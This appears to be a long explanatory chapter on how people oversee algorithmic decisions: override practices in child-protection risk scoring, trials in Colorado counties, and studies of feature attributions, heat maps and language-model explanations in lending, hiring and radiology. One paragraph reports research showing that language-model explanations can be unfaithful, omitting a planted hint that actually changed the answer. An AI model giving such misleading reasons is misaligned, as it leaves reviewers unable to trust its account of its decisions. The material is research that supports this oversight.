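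If override is for **reporting faults**, the worker should tell the people who maintain the tool about the outdated address and the effect of repeated reports. The worker must still decide whether to investigate, and might screen the case in because the child has an unexplained bruise. Fault reports should therefore have their own form, which workers can use without overriding the tool.

So the same file can lead to an investigation, no investigation or only a message to the technical team. Telling staff to "use professional judgement" would permit any of these. Trainers should state which purposes override serves and which takes priority, then show how to apply this to a few cases like this one. They should also tell screeners what to do if they lack the authority to override, since screeners in Allegheny could only make recommendations.

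### Why the number of overrides is a poor target

Managers have good reason to watch overrides. A supervisor who routinely dismisses high scores could leave a child in danger, and the county had evidence that staff were screening out many high-risk children before the tool arrived. But a target for the override rate conflicts with most of the purposes above, because the number of families with facts missing from the model does not depend on how many overrides a manager wants, and a legal limit applies no matter how often a supervisor has already used it as a reason to override.

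The conflict is most serious when the tool malfunctions. Suppose supervisors override 20% of correctly calculated flags and 60% of miscalculated ones. In a normal month, 5 flags out of 100 are miscalculated, and supervisors override 22 flags: 3 miscalculated and 19 correct. Then a database fault raises the number of miscalculated flags to 40 out of 100, and supervisors override 36 flags: 24 miscalculated and 12 correct. Their override rate for each kind of flag hasn't changed, so the rise in the total is a useful warning about the tool. A manager who responded by asking for fewer overrides would suppress that warning and send more families into needless investigations.

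The override rate depends on how it is counted. For the first version of the tool, supervisors overrode 39% of mandatory screen-ins according to the county, 34% according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, and 21% according to Cheng and colleagues. The periods and exclusions differ, and the 21% figure counts children, while the county counts reports. If two offices counted overrides differently, a manager comparing their rates might see a difference in attitude where there was none.

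Kawakami and colleagues recommend that agencies develop measures of decision quality together with workers, give them balanced feedback and state clearly how decision-making power is divided between worker and tool. An agency could do this by recording the purpose of each override and reviewing a random sample of reports, including some where the supervisor followed the tool. A second supervisor could decide each case without seeing the score or the first decision. Disagreements would point to cases worth discussing, and the agency would find bad acceptances as well as bad overrides. This would take staff time, and two supervisors may make the same mistakes, so the agency would also need to track what happened to the children. That evidence is incomplete too, because an agency that screens a report out may never learn what an investigation would have found.

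## A Colorado trial: teaching a score's limits with contrasting examples

Between November 2020 and March 2022, a trial in a large Colorado county randomly assigned whether child-protection workers could see a family's risk score. Before the trial, the workers had gone through examples showing why they should not base decisions on the score alone. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records to follow 4,681 children and found that they suffered less harm when workers could see the score.

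### What the score leaves out

Like its predecessor in Allegheny County, the tool uses a score from 1 to 20 to predict removal from home within two years. It uses several hundred inputs, but most of its predictive power comes from the household's past dealings with child protection. Workers could look up nearly all of this information themselves.

The score does not take into account the allegation that prompted the call, so a report of a broken arm and a report of a missed dental appointment would produce the same score for the same family on the same day.

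Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. After the team heard an allegation read aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged workers to consult the tool but didn't require it, and no score triggered an investigation by default.

### The two examples

In the first training example, a child has no history with child protection, but someone has made a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The score will probably be low because the model's inputs include little besides the missing history and omit the allegation, the most important fact in the case. State law nevertheless requires an investigation. The example teaches workers that a low score can reflect a lack of records and does not mean that the child is safe.

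In the second example, a child has a long history with child protection, and the score is probably high. But the new report describes nothing that state law counts as abuse or neglect, so the team should not investigate, even if the score accurately predicts removal.

The examples work better together than either would alone. The first alone might make workers suspicious of every low score, so that they investigate too many families. The second alone might teach them to dismiss high scores. Together, they give workers a reason to check the allegation whether the score is high or low. This is a judgement based on the design of the examples, and nobody has tested them against other training.

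The law determines the decision in both cases, however, so the score makes no difference. The examples teach workers when to set the score aside, but not how to use it when the law permits either decision. A third example could teach this, such as a vague report of bruising about a child with a score of 19 and several earlier reports of injuries. The score can't establish how the child got the bruises, but it is a reason to reread the earlier reports and ask whether they describe the same pattern.

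### Reading the scale

In this county, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14% chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, though the scale can mislead people into reading it as a 75% risk. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance, so even among children with the highest score, slightly more than half would stay at home.

The chance of removal also rises unevenly with the score. Between scores of 1 and 15, it rises from under 0.5% to 14%, or about one percentage point per step. Between 15 and 20, it rises by another 34 percentage points, or almost seven per step. A two-point difference in score therefore matters much more at the top of the scale than near the bottom.

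The screen showed these percentages, and Grimon and Mills report that workers knew the relationship was uneven. In meetings, though, workers seem to have discussed only the score. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that workers reviewing simulated cases were unsure what a score meant. A trainer could address this by asking workers to put each score into words, such as "about 14 in 100 children with this score are removed within two years".

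The same score can also mean different things in different counties. In nearby Douglas County, which used an earlier version of the tool, a score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal. A worker who moved between the two counties would have to relearn the scale.

### What happened to the children

Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of decisions where it was available, and they may have looked at it more often without recording it.

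Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index that averaged counts of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). If seeing the score made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4.6% of the time. For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for those who did not.

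Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to between 13 and 14. This result is less certain, with a p-value of 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The researchers preregistered the six kinds of visit, but not the method of combining them. Other methods also showed a reduction, though the weakest result had a p-value of 0.100. Coding errors disrupted the randomisation for some families, so the researchers excluded 238 children. They found no clear change in how often people reported the children again.

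The trial also provides some evidence on whether such tools narrow racial gaps, which was unclear from Allegheny's before-and-after figures. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than other children. With the score, the gap was 13 points smaller, but only 170 of the children were Black, and a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

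### How the score may have helped

Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and the rate hardly varied with the score in either group. One reason is that many high-scoring children had already been investigated, so another investigation might have achieved little. Of those with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year.

With the tool, teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, the children they screened out later had fewer hospital visits related to harm. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams screened in with the tool, compared with 6% without it.

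The teams' notes provide some evidence of how this happened. When the score was available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. The word counts fit this explanation, but words in hurried notes are weak evidence of what workers were thinking. The researchers also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

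### What the trial cannot say about training

The trial randomized which families had a visible score, not which workers received training. The same pool of about 170 workers discussed both groups of families, so the trial compares trained workers with and without a score. It therefore can't show whether the two examples were essential to the result or workers would have done just as well without them.

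Grimon and Mills found some informal evidence that the lesson lasted. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool summarised a family's history and did not capture every kind of future risk. But supervisors were the ones who usually operated the tool, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

To isolate the effect of the examples, an agency could randomly assign whole offices to receive either the examples or a plain description of the tool. Assigning individual workers would be less reliable, because they decide in teams and would share what they learned.

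### Douglas County: a limit that explains every disagreement

Staff in Douglas County also learned about their tool's limits. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of recorded meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with access to the score. All the workers had attended a mandatory three-hour training, which taught them that the score came from historical data, did not take account of the current report and did not require any particular decision.

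Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and, as in Allegheny, ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team dismissed an 8. But a middling score can mean a low risk. In Douglas County, any score below 9 meant less than a 5% chance of removal, which could have been useful to an undecided team.

Workers accepted scores that matched the team's view, and the researchers saw nobody question one. When a score didn't match, workers usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to the past, was too sensitive to particular risk factors or lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall.

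Some of these explanations were sound. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns behind it were old and the agency had already investigated them, which is the same lesson as the second Colorado example. Other explanations were guesses, and at least one was wrong. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use them. Since the study did not track what later happened to the children, it can't show how often the teams were right to disagree.

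The tool never has information about the current report, so a worker can cite that limit to dismiss any unwelcome score. But the limit applies equally to scores the worker agrees with. If a team wants to screen out a report and the tool gives a score of 1, the score provides little support for that decision when the child has no history. Trainers could therefore ask workers to consider the limit even when they agree with a score.

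They could also ask for a specific fact, such as "The earlier reports were about a partner who has since moved out." The team can check this, and it explains why this family's history may be a poor guide to its future. A general reason like "The score is only high because of the history" would excuse ignoring any high score. Neither exercise has any experimental support yet.

One of the two changed decisions shows a better use of a score. A team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, one worker returned to the child's lacerations. They might have come from scratching, but the person who made the report could not rule out abuse. The score gave the team no new information about the injury, but it led them to take their own uncertainty seriously.

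The two counties also used the score at different times. Douglas County told teams to open it after their initial discussion and assessment, while teams in the randomised trial saw it before they deliberated. Deciding first protects people from following the score uncritically, but may also lead them to defend their first assessment. No study has compared the two sequences with these workers, and the Douglas recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when staff were still getting used to it.

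### Fading effects, and the influence of a colour

In a third study, a similar score had small effects that faded. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, examined an unnamed county in the western United States where a technical problem let only morning teams see the score. The county told the supervisors leading the meetings to treat the score as an additional piece of information and otherwise deliberate as before. The researchers conclude that, overall, the tool reduced investigations of low-risk families but did not increase investigations of high-risk ones.

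This is weaker evidence than the randomised trial. Morning and afternoon teams received different kinds of report, and unreliable timestamps prevented the researchers from properly comparing the two teams before and after the tool was introduced. The paper is also inconsistent, since one passage attributes the effect to screening in more low-risk reports, not fewer. Vaithianathan led development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so she is not a disinterested evaluator of this kind of software.

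The screen gave each score a colour and a risk category, but the county had not attached a recommended action to any of them. Teams still investigated more often when a family's predicted risk was just high enough to turn the display from orange to red. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, and teams investigated less often when the predicted risk was just above the lowest one. Two families just either side of the orange-red boundary have almost the same predicted risk, so a trainer could show workers such a pair and ask whether the colour should change the decision.

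Haim and Vaithianathan propose that agencies might, as Allegheny does, presume that a high score warrants investigation unless the team gives reasons against it. The randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that this is needed. When teams worked without the tool, the children who scored 20 but were screened out later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, though this difference too falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.070). Workers using the score at their own discretion seem to have found most of the children a mandatory rule would be meant to catch.

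### Knowing the inputs but not the reasons

In the randomised trial, workers knew what information the model used and what it predicted, but nobody explained why a particular family scored 17 rather than 7. The apparent benefits therefore did not depend on explanations of individual scores, though such explanations might have increased them.

In Douglas County, a simple list of inputs would have corrected the mistaken belief about criminal records. But the workers who attributed one family's high score to "the alcohol" could have checked that guess only by seeing how much each fact had contributed to the score.

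## What model explanations show, and whether they help reviewers catch errors

Many decision-support tools display an explanation beside each recommendation. Hiring software may highlight words in a CV, a radiology tool may colour part of a scan, and a language model may write out its reasons. An explanation could have shown the Douglas County workers whether alcohol had raised a family's score, but it is less clear whether it would have helped them notice a misleading score. In many experiments, explanations changed how often people followed the tool without making them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

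### Dividing a score among its inputs

A feature attribution is an explanation that divides a model's output among its inputs. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a score that simply adds its inputs together. Suppose a bank estimates the risk of a loan like this:

score = 10 + 3 × (missed payments last year) − 0.5 × (years in current job)

The average applicant has missed one payment and has been in the same job for six years, which gives a score of 10 + 3 − 3 = 10. Another applicant has missed four payments and has been in the job for two years, which gives 10 + 12 − 1 = 21. To explain the difference, the software multiplies each input's weight by the applicant's distance from the average:

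contribution of an input = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Missed payments contribute 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 points, and the short time in the job contributes −0.5 × (2 − 6) = 2 points. Together they account for the 11-point difference between 21 and 10. The constant term, also 10, cancels because it is added to every applicant's score.

These numbers depend on the average with which the software compares each applicant. For an applicant who has missed exactly one payment, missed payments contribute zero points, even though the model uses them. If the bank instead compared applicants with people it had recently rejected, who had missed four payments on average, the 9-point contribution would also fall to zero, with no change to the model or the score. Reviewers therefore need to know which average the software uses.

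Most models do more than add up separate points for each input. If missed payments matter only for people in a new job, the effect of each input depends on the other, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide the points between them. Two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, handle this differently. SHAP averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. LIME alters the input many times, records how the output changes and fits an additive score to the results. The reviewer sees a description of that simpler score, which may match the real model poorly.

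### Identical scores with different explanations

Suppose the bank automatically sends one reminder letter for each missed payment. In its records, the number of missed payments (a) always equals the number of letters (b), and both average 1. Model 4a calculates the score as 4 × a and Model 4b as 4 × b, so each past customer gets the same score from both models.

An applicant with three missed payments and three letters scores 12 on both models, which is 8 points above the average of 4. Model 4a's explanation credits all 8 points to the missed payments, and Model 4b's credits all 8 to the letters. Other formulas also give the same scores:

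| Formula | Applicant's score | Average score | Points credited to missed payments | Points credited to letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4b | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 2a + 2b | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5a − b | 12 | 4 | 10 | −2 |

A reviewer who saw the last explanation might conclude that reminder letters make a customer safer. Each of the four explanations describes its own formula correctly, but the bank can't tell from its records which formula is best, because all four make the same prediction for every customer in those records.

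The choice of formula matters once the pattern breaks. If the bank stops sending letters to customers who use its app, an applicant with three missed payments and no letters scores 12 on Model 4a and 0 on Model 4b. A reviewer who knows that Model 4b depends entirely on letters and that this applicant uses the app has good reason to reject the low score. Attributions are probably most useful as a guide to which inputs to check.

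The models' explanations do not show what causes people to default. Sending fewer letters would not make the loan safer, because letters don't make anyone miss a payment. Model 4a's explanation isn't evidence of a cause either, although it looks more sensible, since losing a job could lead to both the missed payments and a later default.

An attribution also can't include a fact that the model never received. If the three payments failed because of a fault in the bank's own system, the explanation looks the same. Likewise, the Colorado teams could not have learned from an attribution how serious an allegation was.

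An attribution also does not show whether the score is right. The software calculates the attribution from the model and the inputs, so two applicants with identical inputs get identical explanations, even if one repays the loan and the other defaults. A reviewer can tell them apart only with information that is not in the inputs.

### Heat maps and counterfactuals

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most affected the model's output. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, with the map highlighting part of the lung where a doctor would expect to find the disease. The map doesn't show what in that area affected the output, which could have been an infection or an old scar.

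The highlighted area may also be wrong. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley reports on a study in which all seven heat-map methods tested did consistently worse than radiologists on ten common conditions in chest X-rays. When a map highlights an irrelevant area, either the model used the wrong part of the image or the map misrepresents the model, and a reviewer looking at one X-ray can't tell which.

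A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If the bank refuses loans to applicants who score above 10, the applicant with a score of 12 is refused. Model 4a's counterfactual for this applicant is two missed payments instead of three, which would give a score of 8. Model 4b's is two letters instead of three. A counterfactual is easier to understand than a list of points, but it is no better at identifying causes. For images, software can generate an altered version that would have received a different answer.

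*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of earlier studies, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 non-experts to see counterfactual images or one of two other kinds of explanation. The counterfactual images did best on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those results don't show whether people caught the model's mistakes, and greater trust is harmful if it is unwarranted.

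The review also covers a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

### Written reasons from a language model

A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, word by word, so reviewers need to check the explanation too. Its fluent prose makes it look like a record of how the model reached the answer. The reasons it gives may be wrong about the case, or they may be sound but have little to do with what determined the answer.

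An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect what determined the model's answer. A developer can check for this by planting a hint, such as a note in a patient's file suggesting a particular diagnosis. If the model switches to that diagnosis but justifies it only by the symptoms, its explanation has left out what changed the answer. A reviewer can't run this test while handling a single case. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that explanations can be unfaithful in this way, and accept that such explanations are of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. Their own experiment measured how doctors used the explanations and did not test whether the explanations were faithful.

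A reviewer can sometimes catch false claims about the case in a model's explanation. One patient in the study had a mass in her right eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. GPT-4 diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye and listed "Pathological Confirmation" among its reasons. The case description reported only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis, and gave no laboratory result. A careful reader could notice this, but rejecting the diagnosis because of the unsupported reason would have been a mistake, since the patient did have a melanoma of the eye.

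Fluent explanations can also be too persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations from a language model made the lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which covers the version published in 2026, reports that every kind of explanation improved non-experts' accuracy, largely because they deferred to the AI.

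Deferring to the AI more often raises average accuracy if the AI is usually better than the person, but an organisation doesn't want a reviewer to defer when the AI is wrong. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. This fits the mammogram experiment described earlier, in which wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most.

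### Highlighted words and gender bias

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) ran an experiment that resembles the choice between Models 4a and 4b. They recruited 600 lay people online and showed each participant 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation to classify its subject as a professor or a teacher. Participants made the final choice and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

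The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies. One used words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". They then chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendation. A third of the participants saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the task-relevant model, a third saw highlights on those that mattered most to the gender model, and a third saw no highlights.

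Eight of the 14 recommendations were right. The six wrong ones all followed gender stereotypes, classifying three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

Highlighting task-relevant words or gendered words did not improve accuracy. Participants were right 59.5% of the time with no highlighting, 56.9% with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time.

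Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw task-relevant words highlighted. They rejected more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones, so their catch rate and false override rate both rose. They also considered the AI less fair, rating it 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 in the other group. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest, but were no better at choosing which ones to override.

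The task-relevant model made the same stereotyped mistakes as the model that seemed to use pronouns to predict occupations, which people understandably distrust, but its highlighting did not show this. A reviewer who sees only task-relevant words in an explanation therefore can't conclude that the model treats men and women equally, because other words can be associated with gender even when the model has no access to pronouns.

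The gendered highlighting did spread errors more evenly between women and men. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 percentage points. With gendered highlighting, the gap fell to 9.7 points because participants mistook fewer of the women and more of the men for teachers. With task-relevant highlighting, the gap widened. An employer that wants overrides to counteract bias might count the smaller gap as a success, but it doesn't help an employer that wants overrides to correct errors.

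The participants were not recruiters, and the AI was wrong far more often than a useful tool would be, so the size of the effect could well differ in a real hiring office. But the experiment isolates the effect of the explanation unusually well, because all three groups received the same recommendations.

### Clinicians and a model that measured age

Highlighted words may be too subtle a clue. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment in which the explanations were much more obviously wrong. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read vignettes (short written cases) about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia,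 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

Clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

One of the biased models predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so its heat maps highlighted the bones, which become less dense with age, rather than the lungs. Another predicted heart failure in overweight patients, and its maps highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

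| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

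Jabbour told MDedge that the researchers had considered the explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. Participants may have missed this because the map showed only coloured bones. To recognise the problem, a clinician had to work out that the bones indicated age and that the model was using age in place of signs of disease. Someone looking at the map could also assume that the software had detected something in the image that a person would miss.

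The participants were mostly young (median age 34), and other clinicians might understand X-ray heat maps better. A trainer could show reviewers a heat map from a faulty model and explain what it shows, but this experiment did not test that kind of training.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues, however, found a large benefit from one explanation format. They gave 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, the same 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

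A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists);
- a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each (30 radiologists);
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23 radiologists).

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice and recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. The ranges below reflect whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. For the list, they refer to the first diagnosis.

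| Format | AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points (p = 0.040), but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

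Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists judging better whether the advice was right, but the figures support only part of this. Radiologists followed right advice more often with step-by-step reasoning than with a short answer, which lowered the false override rate in the earlier formula. They rejected about the same share of wrong recommendations in both cases, so the reasoning did not visibly help them catch errors.

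Rejecting fewer correct recommendations is still a benefit, especially if the tool is usually right. But an organisation that buys step-by-step explanations to catch more errors may be disappointed. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning behind it contained errors, and 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was correct. Following the diagnosis despite flawed reasoning did no harm in these cases, because the diagnosis was correct, but it suggests that the radiologists weren't using the reasoning as a strict test.

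Some of the benefit also came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 in the short format. One case is 5% of the test, so this could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for the accuracy of the advice. They found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases the AI got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this excluded the cases where the format most affected the advice.

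LMU Klinikum's press release (2026) warns that short answers and lists of diagnoses without explanation can create misplaced confidence. Radiologists usually followed the first diagnosis on a list even when it was wrong, but they rejected short answers about as readily as step-by-step ones, so the warning fits the lists but not the short answers.

The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. In the step-by-step group, the model was right in 80% of cases, and radiologists rejected between 6.0% and 9.2% of its right answers. To match the model's accuracy, they would have had to correct between 24% and 37% of its wrong answers. They rejected about 70% of the wrong answers, so they must often have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

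### Explanations that reviewers can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on explanations, finds that some explanations improved decisions, but many failed to make people rely on AI more appropriately, and some made reliance worse. It argues that explanations help when they let a person verify the recommendation. For example, if accounting software flags an invoice as a duplicate and displays the earlier invoice, a clerk can compare the two and see whether the software is right. If it only shows that the amount contributed 60% of the score and the supplier 40%, the clerk still has to search for the earlier invoice.

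This helps explain the mixed results. The highlighted words in the biographies showed what the model had used, but a person can't verify someone's occupation by knowing that a model gave weight to "research". The heat maps offered a better check because they showed the model using the wrong part of the body, but clinicians had to recognise what that meant. A radiologist can compare the claims about a patient in step-by-step medical reasoning with the scan and the description, but the radiologists in the experiment did not reject more wrong diagnoses as a result.

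Other studies have found benefits, and these findings need the same scrutiny. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which marking the relevant area on an X-ray improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Marking an area is useful if it draws a physician's attention to something they can recognise but might have overlooked.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports better decisions, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so the study can't show whether people would have caught a mistake. Anything that made people follow the advice more often, even an uninformative explanation, would have improved their results.

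*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* offers better evidence that explanations can help with errors. In some cases, the AI and the participant's first judgement were both wrong, and seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction moved people towards the right answer. The researchers suggest that the explanations made people reflect on their own decisions. If so, an explanation that describes the model poorly may still sometimes be useful because it makes the reviewer reconsider the case.

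### What a trainer can say about an explanation panel

Trainers may be tempted to promise that a tool's explanation panel will reveal its mistakes. For the bank's loan tool, more careful statements would be:

| Claim to avoid | What the trainer can say |
|---|---|
| "The panel shows why this applicant is likely to default." | "It shows which inputs moved the score above or below that of an average applicant." |
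| "If the reasons look sensible, the score is probably right." | "A wrong score can come with sensible reasons, so compare them with the file." |
| "The panel doesn't mention gender, so the model is fair to women." | "Other inputs may be related to gender. We need to compare results for many applicants to find out." |
| "The written summary records how the model decided." | "The model generated the summary as well as the answer. Check any facts in it that affect your decision." |

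The trainer can then show reviewers how to use the panel. If it attributes 8 points to three missed payments, a reviewer can check that the payments were missed and ask the applicant why. If the bank's own system failed, the reviewer has found grounds for an override that no panel could have shown. If the payments were missed for ordinary reasons, the panel gives the reviewer no grounds for an override, even if 8 points seems odd.

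Reviewers could also practise with the explanations from Models 4a and 4b. The trainer would show both for the same applicant and ask whether the bank's decision should depend on which one appears. It should not, unless the reviewer knows that one of the inputs is misleading, for example because this customer no longer receives letters. The exercise is the author's suggestion, and nobody has tested it.

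An organisation doesn't have to show explanations, and the Colorado teams apparently did well without them. Before adding an explanation panel, an organisation could give all reviewers the same cases, show the panel to a randomly chosen half of them, and compare the two groups' catch rates and false override rates. Asking reviewers whether they find the panel helpful would be easier but much less informative. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all three formats about equally helpful, even though they followed the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists more than twice as often as the wrong short answers.

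## Practice cases: experiments on learning when to rely on a model

Reviewers can learn about a tool by working through practice cases before they handle real ones. In a practice case, the reviewer sees a file and the tool's output, then makes a decision. Often the trainer then reveals the right answer and whether the tool got it. Two of the experiments below measured how people responded to wrong advice, and practice did not clearly help them reject more of it in either experiment. Practice did have other benefits, including fewer rejections of good advice.

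### Novices screening child-maltreatment reports

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment on child-maltreatment screening, the kind of work Allegheny County's hotline staff do. Novices practised making decisions with AI predictions, at a faster pace than the job allows and with no real family at risk. Their pattern of disagreement with the AI came to resemble that of experienced workers. Participants' explanations show that they used the written case descriptions, which the model did not have, to learn when to rely on a prediction.

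The researchers wanted to develop a skill they call critical use, which means weighing a model's prediction against knowledge that the reviewer has and the model lacks. Suppose a tool gives a toddler's family a low score, but the caller is a nursery teacher who describes bruises of different ages, and the model doesn't receive that description. A screener who investigates because of the bruises is using the score critically, while one who investigates because the tool "has been giving low scores all week" is not, even though the decision is the same. Following a score can also be critical use if the screener has looked for something the model missed and found nothing.

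Most experiments on reliance compare each decision with a known right answer. This works only if that answer fits both the model's prediction target and the reviewer's goal. Allegheny's model predicted outcomes over two years, but its workers were concerned with immediate safety. For example, a child may be safe today but enter care 18 months later, after the mother falls ill. A trainer who grades this practice case by the model's target will mark a decision to screen it out as wrong, even though the worker judged the child's immediate safety correctly.

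*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by much of the same team, makes this point about existing measures of performance, arguing that marking workers on the tool's target assumes they should learn to act like the tool. The paper sketches two exercises. In one, workers decide real historical cases with the AI's prediction and get immediate feedback, which still requires someone to choose what counts as a good decision. In the other, workers guess the score before seeing it. This has a clear right answer and might have corrected the belief among Allegheny workers that having more children raises a family's score. But a worker could become good at guessing scores without learning when to disregard them.

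### Whether resembling experienced workers is an improvement

Allegheny's screeners often noticed when a score was wrongly low, which is a reason to teach novices to disagree with the score as they did. But the screeners also had mistaken beliefs about the score, and some felt pressure to agree with it, so novices could pick up these bad habits along with the skill.

Novices and experienced workers can also show similar patterns of disagreement with the model but reach different decisions about particular families. Suppose each group rejects 40 of the same 100 high scores. If the novices chose theirs at random, both groups would reject only about 16 of the same scores, and they would reach different decisions for about 48 families.

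The participants' explanations are better evidence, because they refer to facts the model lacked. But people can write a sensible reason for a decision they made on other grounds. A stricter test would give half the participants the report with the bruises and the other half an identical report without them. If both halves investigated equally often, the bruises weren't the reason, even if participants wrote that they were.

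The experiment supports the claim that short practice can change how novices disagree with a tool. To find out whether the new disagreements protect children better, researchers would need to know what happened to the children, or at least have a panel judge each case.

### Choosing examples by calculation

When trainers know the right answers, they can use software to choose the practice cases. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) based their method on a theory of how people learn from examples, in which someone who meets a new case recalls similar ones and does what was right in those cases.

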